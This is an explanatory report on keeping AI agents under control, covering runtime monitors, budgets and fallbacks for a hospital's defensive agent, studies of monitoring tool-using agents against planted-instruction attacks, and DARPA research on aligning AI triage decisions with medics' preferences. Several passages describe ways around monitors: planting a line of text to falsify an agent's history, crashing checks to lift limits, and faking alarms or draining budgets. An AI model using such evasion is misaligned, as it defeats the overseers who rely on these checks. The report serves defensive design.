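The agent may fail during an attack. The Simplex design, developed at the Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a much simpler one that engineers can test thoroughly. A third component monitors the system and switches control to the simple controller while the system can still recover. Some aircraft use a similar automatic takeover.

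The hospital's simple controller might be a short program that keeps existing isolations in place and blocks file-sharing between servers. It could take over if the agent stops responding or if three servers start encrypting files. Engineers can use an aircraft's speed, height and direction to calculate when it must pull up, but nobody has a comparable equation for a hospital network. The threshold of three servers is therefore partly a guess, and the hospital should err towards switching to the simple controller early.

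Finally, the analyst may need to halt the agent. Kang and colleagues require at least two independent ways to do this, such as a button on her console and a separate connection to the login service that disables the agent's account. If each fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both will fail in about one of every 400 attempts. But if both depend on a network link that the agent has cut, neither will work. Kang and colleagues also require that halting the agent reduces its access without creating new ways for attackers to get in, so a permanent emergency account with full administrator rights would be a poor choice.

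### What a monitor can guarantee

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. An example is "the agent never has more than 20 laptops isolated at once". Such a monitor can't enforce "the agent eventually reconnects every laptop it isolates", because that requires something good to happen.

The proof depends on the monitor observing only the steps of the current run so far. The monitor has no information about what the program might have done instead, so it must judge each run separately. If the steps so far are unacceptable, it must stop the program, even if a later step might have put things right. And it can reject a run only after a finite number of steps. Together, these conditions imply that every unacceptable run reaches a point after which nothing could make it acceptable.

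Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs and σ any run. Write σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps and τ for any continuation. Then Γ is a safety property if

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is some *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ for every τ

The limit on laptops meets this definition. Once the agent has 21 laptops isolated at once, it has broken the rule, whatever it does next. The promise to reconnect every laptop doesn't meet it, because the agent could still reconnect a laptop however long it has been offline. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where it has to stop the agent. Stopping the agent would also make reconnection less likely.

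Stopping the agent can't enforce every safety property. "No laptop stays isolated for more than an hour" is a safety property, because nothing can undo the violation once the hour has passed. But a laptop that is already isolated stays isolated when the agent is stopped, so the hospital needs a timer that reconnects it automatically.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can stop a program, suppress its actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions until they form an acceptable sequence, then release them together. Suppose the hospital requires a log entry for every firewall change but allows either to come first. If the agent requests the change first, a monitor that can only stop programs has to reject it, because the log entry might never come. A monitor that can also suppress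 and insert actions can hold the change until the agent has written the entry.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some requirements that something good eventually happens. For example, they can enforce a rule that a program must eventually carry out an audit if it does anything at all. The monitor withholds all the program's other actions until the audit happens, so a program that never carries out the audit can't do anything else.

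Even these monitors can't enforce every such promise. Suppose the agent must eventually reconnect every server it isolates. It might isolate server A, then B, reconnect A, isolate C, reconnect B, and so on forever. It eventually reconnects every server, but at least one is always offline after the first step. A monitor that held the actions back until all the servers were reconnected would never release them. The hospital could enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a time limit for reconnecting each server.

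Holding actions back is also of limited use in an emergency. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email and then wait for a real reply. It also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on timing, such as isolating a server before ransomware spreads. The ability to edit actions therefore helps more with records and approvals than with containment.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

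Suppose the hospital has two login servers, and either can do the work of both. Isolating one causes little disruption, so a monitor that checks each action separately could approve isolating both, which would lock out all the staff. Oktenli warns about this problem in military systems, where an agent may take hundreds of small actions a minute.

The monitor needs to keep a record of earlier actions. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Its monitor needs only two states. It starts in one that permits both reading and sending, and moves to one that blocks sending as soon as the program reads a file. The hospital's monitor could likewise record that one login server is offline and block any attempt to isolate the other.

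Some rules depend on how information has moved between steps. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor keeps a graph of which documents, messages and actions may have influenced each later action. It can block an outgoing email if both a secret file and an untrusted document may have influenced it, even through several intermediate steps. The monitor would allow the same email if only public information had influenced it.

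A cumulative budget is cruder but can limit harm that nobody has described in a rule. Let *w*<sub>i</sub> be the disruption caused by action *i*, and *B* the most disruption that the hospital will accept at one time. The monitor allows another action only if the total stays within the budget:

*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *B*

Suppose isolating a laptop uses one point, isolating a server uses five and the budget is 20. The agent could isolate four servers, or two servers and ten laptops, and would get the points back as staff reconnected the machines. But isolating both login servers would use only ten points, so the hospital also needs a specific rule for that combination. An attacker could also use up the budget by setting off false alarms on laptops before attacking a server. Separate budgets for laptops and servers would make this harder.

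Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used recordings of AI agents to test monitors with memory. Their rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting data, making payments or sending information outside. The monitor flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks that consisted mostly of individually harmless steps. But on AgentDojo, a test of whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the monitor suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for automatically blocking actions.

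They attribute many of the false alarms to missing information. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so in practice the monitor flagged any risky type of action. On banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs, because ordinary banking involves payments. Defensive software would probably have the same problem, since its ordinary work is isolating computers and suspending accounts. Its monitor would need information about why the agent was taking these actions.

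The warnings also came late. Of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, the monitor flagged 52% before the last harmful action, 18% only at that action and 30% not at all. Its early warnings typically came just one action ahead. A monitor that blocks actions automatically could still prevent the harm at the last step, but a human supervisor would have almost no time to respond.

Attackers can also falsify the history. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule about where an agent had found a payee's details. An attacker could evade the rule in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged by planting a single line of text. Linking the details to the specific search that produced them prevented this without causing more false alarms.

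Tests with complete information give better results. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports correct decisions in all eight of its multi-step cases, but its designers developed the cases and the rules together. The result is good evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules would cover an unfamiliar attack.

### What enforcement costs

Monitors can greatly reduce rule-breaking, but they sometimes also block useful work. The table compares agents with and without enforcement. In the airline tests, following the policy is part of completing the task, so there is no separate figure for attacks.

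| Source and test | Harmful tasks or successful attacks, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, robot doing household tasks | Up to 79%, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, airline, three models | – | 74.7% → 81.5% |
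| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-4o-mini | – | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-5.2 | – | 61.2% → 71.6% |

The two AgentDojo results are not directly comparable. Palumbo and colleagues added their monitor to an agent that already had a simple defence, which repeated the user's request after each batch of results. They also fixed their policy in advance, while Shi and colleagues' system changed the agent's permissions during each task. In the test shown here, that system automatically approved every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed those requests instead, no attacks succeeded.

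Enforcement helped in the airline tests because breaking the policy usually meant failing the task. When the monitor blocked a forbidden cancellation, the agent could look for a permitted solution. Defensive software might also benefit if a monitor stopped it from isolating the wrong server. But on AgentDojo, rules meant to stop attackers also blocked legitimate work. Overly strict containment rules could do the same during a real intrusion.

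The benefit also depends on which check is used. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, almost all of the improvement with GPT-4o-mini came from a rule about which bookings the agent could cancel. That rule was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time. Extra checks helped little in a simulated shop whose software already enforced its own rules. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from similar checks on the same family of tests. A hospital should therefore measure each rule separately, and remove or rewrite those that mostly block sensible actions.

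In Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests, the median check took less than a millisecond, and average task time rose by less than 7%. But in their tests with secret files, tasks took 35–104% longer, partly because agents had to respond to blocked actions. During an attack, a slow search for a permitted alternative could matter much more than the time the check takes. Shields avoid this search because they have a replacement action ready.

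Using a second language model to review each action is slower, and the result depends on how good that model is. *NOMOS* (2026) compared such a reviewer with fixed checks that a model had prepared from the written policy beforehand. Task success did not differ significantly, but the reviewer needed 347 model calls while the agents were working, and the fixed checks needed none. When the reviewer used a model that ran on the organisation's own computers, the share of tasks that agents completed correctly five times in a row was 16 percentage points lower than with the fixed checks. An organisation that loses its internet connection during an attack may not be able to reach a better model.

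How well fixed checks work still depends on who writes the rules. Wang and colleagues' handwritten rules prevented traffic violations in all their driving scenarios, but rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did so in only five of eight. Newer models would probably do better. None of these tests involved containing an intrusion on a working network, so they are better evidence that monitors can enforce rules than that a defensive agent would remain effective under those rules.

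### When stopping is not safe

Monitors often block an action or stop the agent because doing nothing seems safe. This works well when the danger is a leaked file, but badly when the agent is the only defence against ransomware or the only source of medical advice.

A safe fallback therefore has to suit the situation. The examples below are possible choices, and an organisation would need to test its own.

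| What goes wrong | What happens if the system simply stops | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crashes after isolating an infected laptop | The laptop stays offline | Keep it offline until somebody examines it |
| The agent crashes after suspending an on-duty doctor's account | The doctor stays locked out | Restore the account but block bulk downloads |
| The monitor loses access to the change calendar during an attack | The ransomware keeps spreading | Block file-sharing from the affected server and call the analyst |
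| A triage system loses its sensor readings | The soldiers wait for advice | Tell the soldiers at once and direct them to their first-aid training |

The first two rows show why one rule for every crash would be a mistake. The hospital has to record the right fallback for each action before the agent takes it, and store that record somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent.

The monitor can fail too. If one of Reddy and colleagues' checks crashed, their software let the agent's action go ahead, to avoid blocking legitimate work by mistake. This is reasonable in a simulated airline, but on a hospital network an attacker could remove the agent's limits by crashing the checks. Blocking every action when a check crashes would instead let the attacker disable the defence. A Simplex-style controller is a better fallback if it can take a few tested actions without relying on the failed monitor.

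Attackers may fake encryption on three servers to trigger the fallback, just as they might to trigger an emergency exception. The hospital should choose a fallback it could tolerate for several hours and require a person to check the network before the agent regains control.

Triage cannot be safely paused the way a laptop can be left disconnected until morning. If the AI stops, casualties keep bleeding, and soldiers may already have lost time waiting for its advice. Soldiers should start applying tourniquets before the AI responds and continue if it fails, so that relying on it never delays treatment they already know how to give.

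## Handing triage to AI when the only medic is incapacitated

Experienced medics disagree about which of two wounded soldiers should be treated first, so a monitor can't check that decision against a list, as it can check whether a server is protected. In 2022, DARPA started the In the Moment program to find out whether people would hand such decisions to AI, and what would make them willing to.

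### Decisions with no answer key

In its call for research, DARPA asked for software that could make triage decisions with the human off the loop. It ruled out any approach that needed a person to make or supervise the difficult decisions, whether in tests or in use. It defined difficult decisions as those that have no right answer, on which trusted experts often disagree, and which are made under the pressure of limited time, scarce resources and conflicting values.

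Researchers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with the correct ones, but that is impossible here. DARPA instead proposed measuring how closely the software's choices resemble those of people others already trust.

One of its motivating examples is close to the case of the patrol whose medic is unconscious. Soldiers with little medical training would rely on software modelled on a group of carefully chosen triage experts, whose standard the whole force would adopt. In another, engineers tune the software to one person, the commander of a combat hospital, who would probably have to answer for its decisions. The first example suits the patrol better because its soldiers need sound medical judgement, whether or not it resembles their own medic's.

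To compare people with software, researchers ask both the same questions, most of which force a choice between a few options. The answers reveal decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how someone makes hard choices. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe the four that the programme's evaluators used:

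- **Merit focus:** how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone favours patients from their own unit.
- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when treating casualties is dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

A medic's attitude to personal safety is an odd trait to copy in software. If the software copied a brave medic's willingness to risk her own life to reach a casualty, it would risk the life of whichever soldier it sent.

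Each expert's answers give a position on every attribute, and together these positions form a distribution. The alignment score compares the software with that distribution, from 0 for software that decides unlike any of the experts to 1 for software that decides as they typically do. Averaging the experts could produce a standard that none of them holds. For example, if half always stay with their patient and half always search, the average would match neither group. DARPA therefore wanted the software to match the largest cluster of experts in the programme's first phase and a single person in the second. It expected the evaluators to supply perhaps three to five experts, a very small group to set a standard for an army.

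### How software copies a preference

The software company Kitware built decision-makers for the programme in which a language model doesn't choose the action. The model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic then picks the option nearest the target. If *s*(*o*) is the rating of option *o* and *t* is the target, the software picks the option with the smallest

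|*s*(*o*) − *t*|

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop him. A small language model with no target treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When instructed to favour moral merit, it treated the other person first.

Ravichandran and colleagues steered the model with written instructions, but the rating method can produce the same switch. Suppose the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 for merit focus and treating the other person first at 0.9. A medic whose own merit focus is 0.7 is 0.6 away from the first rating and 0.2 away from the second, so the software chooses to treat the other person first. For a medic at 0.3, the distances are reversed, so it chooses to treat the thief first.

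Nothing in this calculation records that the thief might bleed to death. Suppose the designers add medical urgency as a second attribute, with a target of 1, and add up the squared distances:

| Whom to treat first | Merit rating (target 0.7) | Urgency rating (target 1) | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37 |
| The other person | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53 |

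The software now treats the thief first, even for the medic at 0.7. If merit counted double, the totals would be 0.73 and 0.57, and the decision would switch back. The choice of attributes and their weights can therefore matter as much as the medic's measured preferences. Kitware has since added a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to a given decision, so software now does part of this weighting too.

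Separating the ratings from the choice makes the decision easier to check, because a reviewer can see each number and redo the arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why the model gave those numbers. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a language model's written reasoning often differs from the computation that produced its answer.

The early models also copied preferences imperfectly. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested several on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. Cognitive scientists had written the scenarios so that people would find it obvious which answer showed a high or low level of the attribute. The best model, a version of Llama 2, matched high targets 83% of the time and low targets 86%, but only when software combined ten of its answers to each question. In Ravichandran and colleagues' tests,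 four general-purpose models steered by instructions averaged between 66% and 75%. A model that ignored the target would score about 50%, because its answer would be right for either the high or the low version of each question. These models were small and are now old, so current ones would probably do much better.

### What military medical staff preferred

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. They measured each person's attributes, then showed them triage decisions from three sources: an AI set close to those attributes, an AI set far from them, and a baseline with no target. Participants rated how much they trusted each.

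Alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in the trust ratings. But when participants had to choose an AI to delegate to, they picked the aligned one over the baseline 85% of the time.

These results are compatible because people differ a great deal in how much they trust any AI. For example, a sceptical medic might rate their trust in the baseline AI at 1 out of 7 and in the aligned AI at 2, while an enthusiastic medic might rate them at 5 and 6. Both trust the aligned AI more, but alignment accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the four ratings, and the rest comes from the difference between the two medics.

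The 85% matches DARPA's target for the second phase, up from 60% in the first. For trust, DARPA wanted a correlation of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. McVay and colleagues reported a different kind of correlation from the one DARPA specified, so the comparison is rough, but their 0.22 looks well short of both targets.

Both options in the forced choice were AI systems, so a medic who would have refused to use either still had to pick one. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the target as raising the share of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. The forced choice didn't measure that increase, which would be a far more impressive result than a preference for one AI over another.

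*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) had 121 people compare three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children, and let them decline all three. Each adviser shared the participant's values in some respect. When choosing one to consult on a new task, participants declined all three 12% of the time. This rose to 38% when the adviser would act for them. Soldiers with a bleeding friend and no medic would presumably refuse less often, because their alternative is much worse, but neither experiment put anyone in that position.

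McVay and colleagues also tested only medical staff. A medic's trust matters before a mission, when she might agree that the AI may replace her if she is incapacitated. Once she is unconscious, a sergeant and some riflemen have to follow its advice, and they may care more about whether the AI knows medicine than whether it shares their values.

The attributes seem to reflect how people behave, not only how they answer a questionnaire. McVay and colleagues report that people's scores predicted what they later did in a less constrained virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated.

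But a medic's preference for one AI over another doesn't show that its patients would live. Two medics with opposite preferences can each trust the AI that copies them, and if the AIs disagree about a casualty, he may survive under only one of them. DARPA also simplified the medical problem by excluding research on sensors and having evaluators give the software a machine-readable description of the scene. On the patrol, somebody first has to find the injuries, such as a second wound in the back of a quiet casualty.

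The survey by Keswani and colleagues has a similar limitation. They asked 150 Americans which kind of AI they would want in 16 areas of life. In five, including medical allocation and military targeting, a clear majority chose an AI that reasons as a thoughtful person would. But they told respondents to assume that every AI was equally accurate, and an army would need to find out whether that is true.

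### The British trial and the move into cyber defence

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the American methods in trials with military medics in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* says the trials covered merit, affiliation and how far medics consider a patient's expected length and quality of life. Participants worked through scenarios on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. They reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" whose priorities were either close to or far from their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic.

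The researchers told participants only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. DARPA's suggested experiment similarly hides whether a person or a program made each decision. This stops people's general feelings about AI from distorting the comparison. It also means that participants who delegated did so without knowing whether they were relying on a person or a program, and might have refused had they known. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no figures, and Dstl says the findings will inform further research, so the account neither supports nor contradicts the American results.

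DARPA originally planned the second phase around mass-casualty triage and added cyber defence later. Kitware describes cyber defence as a trade-off between confidentiality, integrity (keeping data correct) and availability. The company is testing language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated networks. It has described no cyber results, and McVay and colleagues still list cyber defence as a possible future direction.

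The method could suit a hospital deciding whether to suspend a doctor's account during a theft of records, because the hospital could express as a target how it weighs confidentiality against availability. Managers and clinicians should set that target, not the analyst on call. A security team can also count stolen records and hours of lost access, so it relies less than a medic does on the AI resembling a trusted person.

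### Preferences that a medic should not pass on

The programme measures some preferences that medics are not supposed to act on. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". A medic who treats a lightly wounded friend before a dying stranger breaks that rule, and so does one who makes a prisoner wait because he started the fight. An AI that faithfully copied a medic's affiliation or merit focus would break it too, and might do so on every patrol that carried the software, while a biased medic affects only her own patients.

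The best reply is that measuring a preference doesn't oblige anyone to copy it. The army can bar the AI from considering affiliation or merit, and let it follow a medic's preferences only where honest, competent medics differ. Such cases probably include whether to stay with one patient or look for others, and whether to use most of the blood on one badly wounded man or keep it for two who may need less.

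Deleting affiliation from a language model's list of targets does not exclude it as a preference, because the model keeps whatever tendency it picked up in training. It would be safer to give affiliation a fixed target of zero, or to remove casualties' units and nationalities from the description before the model receives it. The model might still infer affiliation from a uniform or a name, so testers should also swap the affiliation labels while keeping the injuries the same. If the ranking changes when an allied soldier is relabelled as a member of the patrol, the limit has failed.

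A medic who strongly favours her own unit will find an impartial AI less like herself, and McVay and colleagues' results suggest that she will be a little less inclined to delegate to it. The army would then lose some of the trust that the programme set out to build. That seems right, since what the casualties have at stake matters more than the medic's comfort with the software. But this trade-off weakens the case for basing delegation on resemblance to a particular medic at all.

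### Sharing every value, or doing one job well

An AI with somewhat different values could still be worth using if it has much better judgement. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when this is the case. They start with the most demanding kind of delegation, in which a person is willing to let the AI make any decision. For every possible set of options, she must expect the AI's choice to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself.

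They prove that this requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose she could learn everything the AI believes and wants, and call that information *I*. Write *u* for how much she values an outcome and *v* for how much the AI values it. She can delegate everything only if, for any two actions *a* and *b*,

E<sub>her</sub>[*u*(*a*) | *I*] > E<sub>her</sub>[*u*(*b*) | *I*]  ⇒  E<sub>AI</sub>[*v*(*a*)] > E<sub>AI</sub>[*v*(*b*)]

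Whenever she would prefer *a* to *b* after learning what the AI believes and wants, the AI must prefer *a* as well. The proof relies on her delegating *every* decision, which might include a choice between any two actions. If they disagreed about even one pair, the AI would choose the action she thinks is worse when faced with exactly those two.

Delegating one kind of decision to an AI is much less demanding than delegating them all, because many of the disagreements between the AI and the person delegating never come up. Suppose the patrol's sergeant would pick the casualty who most needs help 60% of the time. The AI's medical judgement is right 85% of the time, but it slightly favours the patrol's own members over allied soldiers, and this spoils one in ten of its good decisions. It still picks correctly 76.5% of the time, so the sergeant should let it rank the casualties, but not allocate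 helicopters between his unit and the allied one, where the same bias could affect most decisions.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both the person and the AI weigh probabilities and values consistently, which tired sergeants and language models don't reliably do. The researchers think dropping this assumption would only make universal delegation harder to justify.

They also point out that a more capable agent can change which decisions arise. An army that trusts its triage AI might send out more patrols with no medic at all. Each of those patrols might do better with the AI than without it, but the army could still lose more soldiers overall than when it sent medics. Testing the AI on patrols that have already lost their medic would not reveal this.

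### Finding casualties and treating them

The patrol also needs somebody to examine the casualties before the ranking and treat them afterwards. The DARPA Triage Challenge, a separate competition, tested whether machines could examine them.

The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge, in November 2026, simulated a tornado that had just struck an open-air market. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports 54 casualties, some trapped in basements and collapsed buildings and others slumped in cars or wandering about asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team using its own drones and three four-legged Spot robots, won the $1.5 million grand prize. DARPA reports that the runner-up, DART, won three of the four tests of separate skills: finding casualties, spotting the critically injured quickly and identifying their injuries. RoboScout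 won the fourth, for accurate vital signs.

The rules required the machines to work autonomously, but the machines did not replace medics. *DARPA Triage Challenge*, by Pamplin, set out a plan in which robots searched the scene for five minutes before medics entered, read the robots' findings and began triage. DARPA based half of the final score on finding and classifying casualties by machine, and another fifth on how many severely injured casualties the medics treated before they would have died. The final is therefore good evidence that machines can speed up a medic's work, but it provides little evidence about a scene with no medic.

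Predicting what a casualty will need is harder. Pamplin, who ran the competition, reports that in its second year nine teams used real hospital data to predict which life-saving treatments patients would require. With vital signs alone, only three teams exceeded 70% balanced accuracy for bleeding control, and none exceeded 80%. (Balanced accuracy averages the software's accuracy on patients who needed the treatment and its accuracy on those who didn't, so guessing scores 50%.) Teams with fuller records often did better, but a patrol would not have laboratory tests.

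Robots also miss what their training didn't include. Before the final, a member of the University of Maryland team warned in the university's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots could overlook someone half-buried in rubble or missing a limb, whom a person would recognise. This should be less of a problem for a patrol than for a rescue team, because the patrol's wounded are close together and seven unhurt soldiers can look at them.

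Machines can do much less of the treatment. In May 2026, DARPA was still looking for companies to develop "medicbots" that could drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and splint broken limbs (Peck, 2026, *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*). For now, the soldiers would have to give the treatment themselves, with the AI guiding them.

### Orders for people without a doctor

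Health workers have long treated patients without a doctor present. A medic's standing orders, like an ambulance crew's, specify which signs call for each treatment, what dose to give, and when to stop or call for help. A US Navy submarine usually carries no doctor, so a specially trained enlisted sailor treats the crew under written protocols, supervised by a physician on shore. These orders set limits in advance, much like the permissions a hospital might write for its defensive software.

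However, they assume a trained reader. On the patrol, the AI may know the protocol but can't physically treat anyone, so it would have to guide soldiers who don't know the protocol. The army's physicians would have to write new orders specifying what a soldier with a given level of training may do under the AI's guidance.

In 1961, Leonid Rogozov, the only doctor at a Soviet station in Antarctica, developed appendicitis and had to remove his own appendix. A driver and a meteorologist held the instruments and a mirror. In case he lost consciousness, he had prepared syringes and shown them how to inject him and keep him breathing. He didn't ask them to finish the operation. As the only person qualified to decide what they should do, he chose a few simple steps that untrained people could take to buy time.

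The automated external defibrillator works on the same principle. It analyses the heart's rhythm, gives a bystander instructions and can deliver a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock could correct. The Public Access Defibrillation Trial (2004) compared community volunteers trained in resuscitation with others who also had defibrillators. In the groups with defibrillators, 30 of 128 people whose hearts stopped survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 in those without, and the devices gave no inappropriate shocks. The trial is much better evidence than a survey of trust because it measured survival. But a defibrillator makes one narrow decision from a clear electrical signal, and triage has no equivalent.

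Spaceflight comes closer to the patrol's problem. The crew medical officer on the International Space Station is often not a doctor but can consult one on the ground. Near Mars, a radio signal can take more than 20 minutes each way, so a reply could take over 40 minutes. NASA and Google have built an experimental assistant for such missions. In 2025, three physicians, one of them an astronaut, assessed it on three simulated cases. They judged its diagnosis and plan 88% likely to be correct for an injured ankle, 80% for ear pain and 74% for pain in the side. None of these cases involved life-threatening bleeding, and an astronaut with ear pain has time to ask a follow-up question. The results are therefore more encouraging for a medic cut off from her hospital than for soldiers who have lost their medic under fire.

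### When the patrol's medic goes down

Suppose the army issues the patrol an AI on a rugged tablet, with orders that army physicians have approved. Five soldiers, including the medic, are wounded.

The patrol leader, or the next in command if the leader is also wounded, should declare the medic unfit after a few seconds spent checking whether she responds to her name and can say where she is and what has happened. The AI should not make this declaration, because it would then gain authority through its own judgement, like an agent that decides for itself whether its actions need approval. Her sensors might prompt a check, but their readings can be wrong if a strap slips. Nobody should wait for the declaration before stopping heavy bleeding, and the AI can remind soldiers of their first-aid training whether or not the medic is conscious.

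Incapacity is harder to judge when the medic is concussed than when she is unconscious, because she may insist that she is fine and give dangerous orders. Under US guidelines on combat casualty care, soldiers are already supposed to take weapons and radios from a casualty whose mental state is altered, so an army could reasonably suspend her medical authority on the same grounds. A leader could abuse this power, for example to overrule a medic who insists on treating an enemy prisoner, so the orders should require a second soldier to confirm the test, and the tablet should record the answers.

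Once the leader has declared her unfit, the AI's ranking takes the place of hers. He can still overrule it for tactical reasons, such as having to move in ten minutes, so he is on the loop for those. He can't supervise the medicine, so for medical decisions the human is off the loop and the limits have to do the work. They might look like this:

| Act | May the AI direct it? |
|---|---|
| Apply a tourniquet, press on a wound, keep a casualty warm | Yes, by any soldier |
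| Put a needle into the chest to release trapped air | Only by a soldier trained to do it |
| Give strong painkillers or blood | Only by a soldier trained to do it, if a standing order sets the conditions and dose |
| Cut an airway through the neck | No |
| Label a casualty "expectant" | No, but it may rank him last and order another check within minutes |
| Rank casualties by unit, nationality or blame | No |
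| Send a soldier under fire to reach a casualty | No, the patrol leader decides |

Because a completely blocked airway kills within minutes, the ban on cutting an airway will sometimes lead to the death of a casualty whom even a clumsy attempt might have saved. Without the ban, though, the AI could mistakenly report a blockage, and an untrained soldier following its instructions could kill someone who was still breathing. The army could test AI-guided soldiers on mannequins, including some with clear airways, and lift the ban if the results showed that they would save clearly more people than they harmed.

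If a soldier can bring the medic round simply by clearing her airway, treating her first might help all five casualties, because the patrol would regain its best judge of whom to treat next. Software that ranked casualties only by their injuries would not account for this.

If the medic wakes, she should not regain full authority at once, because someone with bleeding inside the skull can seem well for a while and then deteriorate. It would be sensible to let her veto risky steps immediately, such as a needle in the chest, but not order new ones or remove a tourniquet until she has passed the test that led to her suspension. The leader should repeat the test every few minutes. The AI's authority should also end when another medic arrives or a physician gets through by radio, but not on a timer, which might run out halfway through a treatment.

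Whoever takes over needs to know what the soldiers have done. The tablet should show each casualty's injuries, the drugs given and the minute each tourniquet went on. A tourniquet left tight for more than about two hours can begin to damage the limb, and nobody can tell how long it has been on by looking at it.

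## Machines that already take over from a lone operator

Engineers built machines that act for an incapacitated pilot or patient long before anyone proposed that AI should stand in for an unconscious medic. Some fighter jets pull up by themselves just before they would hit the ground. Some light aircraft can land without a pilot, and an implanted defibrillator can shock its owner's heart back into rhythm. These machines are conventional automation. Each does one narrow task by following rules that engineers or doctors set beforehand, and none has to choose which of several people to help.

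### Pulling a jet away from the ground

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told him to pull up, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, the jet automatically rolled its wings level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

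The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts a jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, it takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then gives control back, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. That is the only manoeuvre it may perform, and the pilot can override the system or turn it off. It uses no machine learning, as Hobbs and Li point out in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023).

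The US Air Force began installing the system in F-16s in 2014, and by 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to Hobbs and Li. Some of those pilots might have recovered by themselves. The Arizona student, for example, was regaining consciousness and pulled harder on the controls during the recovery, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. But the total is plausible given earlier losses. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 crashes in which a pilot flew a working F-16 into the ground, killing 24 people, according to Fabara's *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012). That is 2.6 crashes a year, compared with 1.3 saves a year since 2014.

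Before the Air Force adopted Auto GCAS, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the system failed more often than once in 550 recoveries, it would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving this. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and a fault elsewhere in the aircraft can disable the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 in South Korea that partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Within half a minute, the navigation system that shows the pilot where the horizon is had started to fail, and so had Auto GCAS, which left him without automatic protection when he was most likely to need it.

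### Why it acts at the last moment

The designers ranked the system's three requirements:

1. **Do no harm.** It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand, or put either in a dangerous situation.
2. **Do not interfere.** The pilot must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

The purpose of Auto GCAS comes last among its design priorities because pilots can turn the system off, and it cannot save anyone when it is off. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot said that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore made it wait until after a human pilot would have pulled up.

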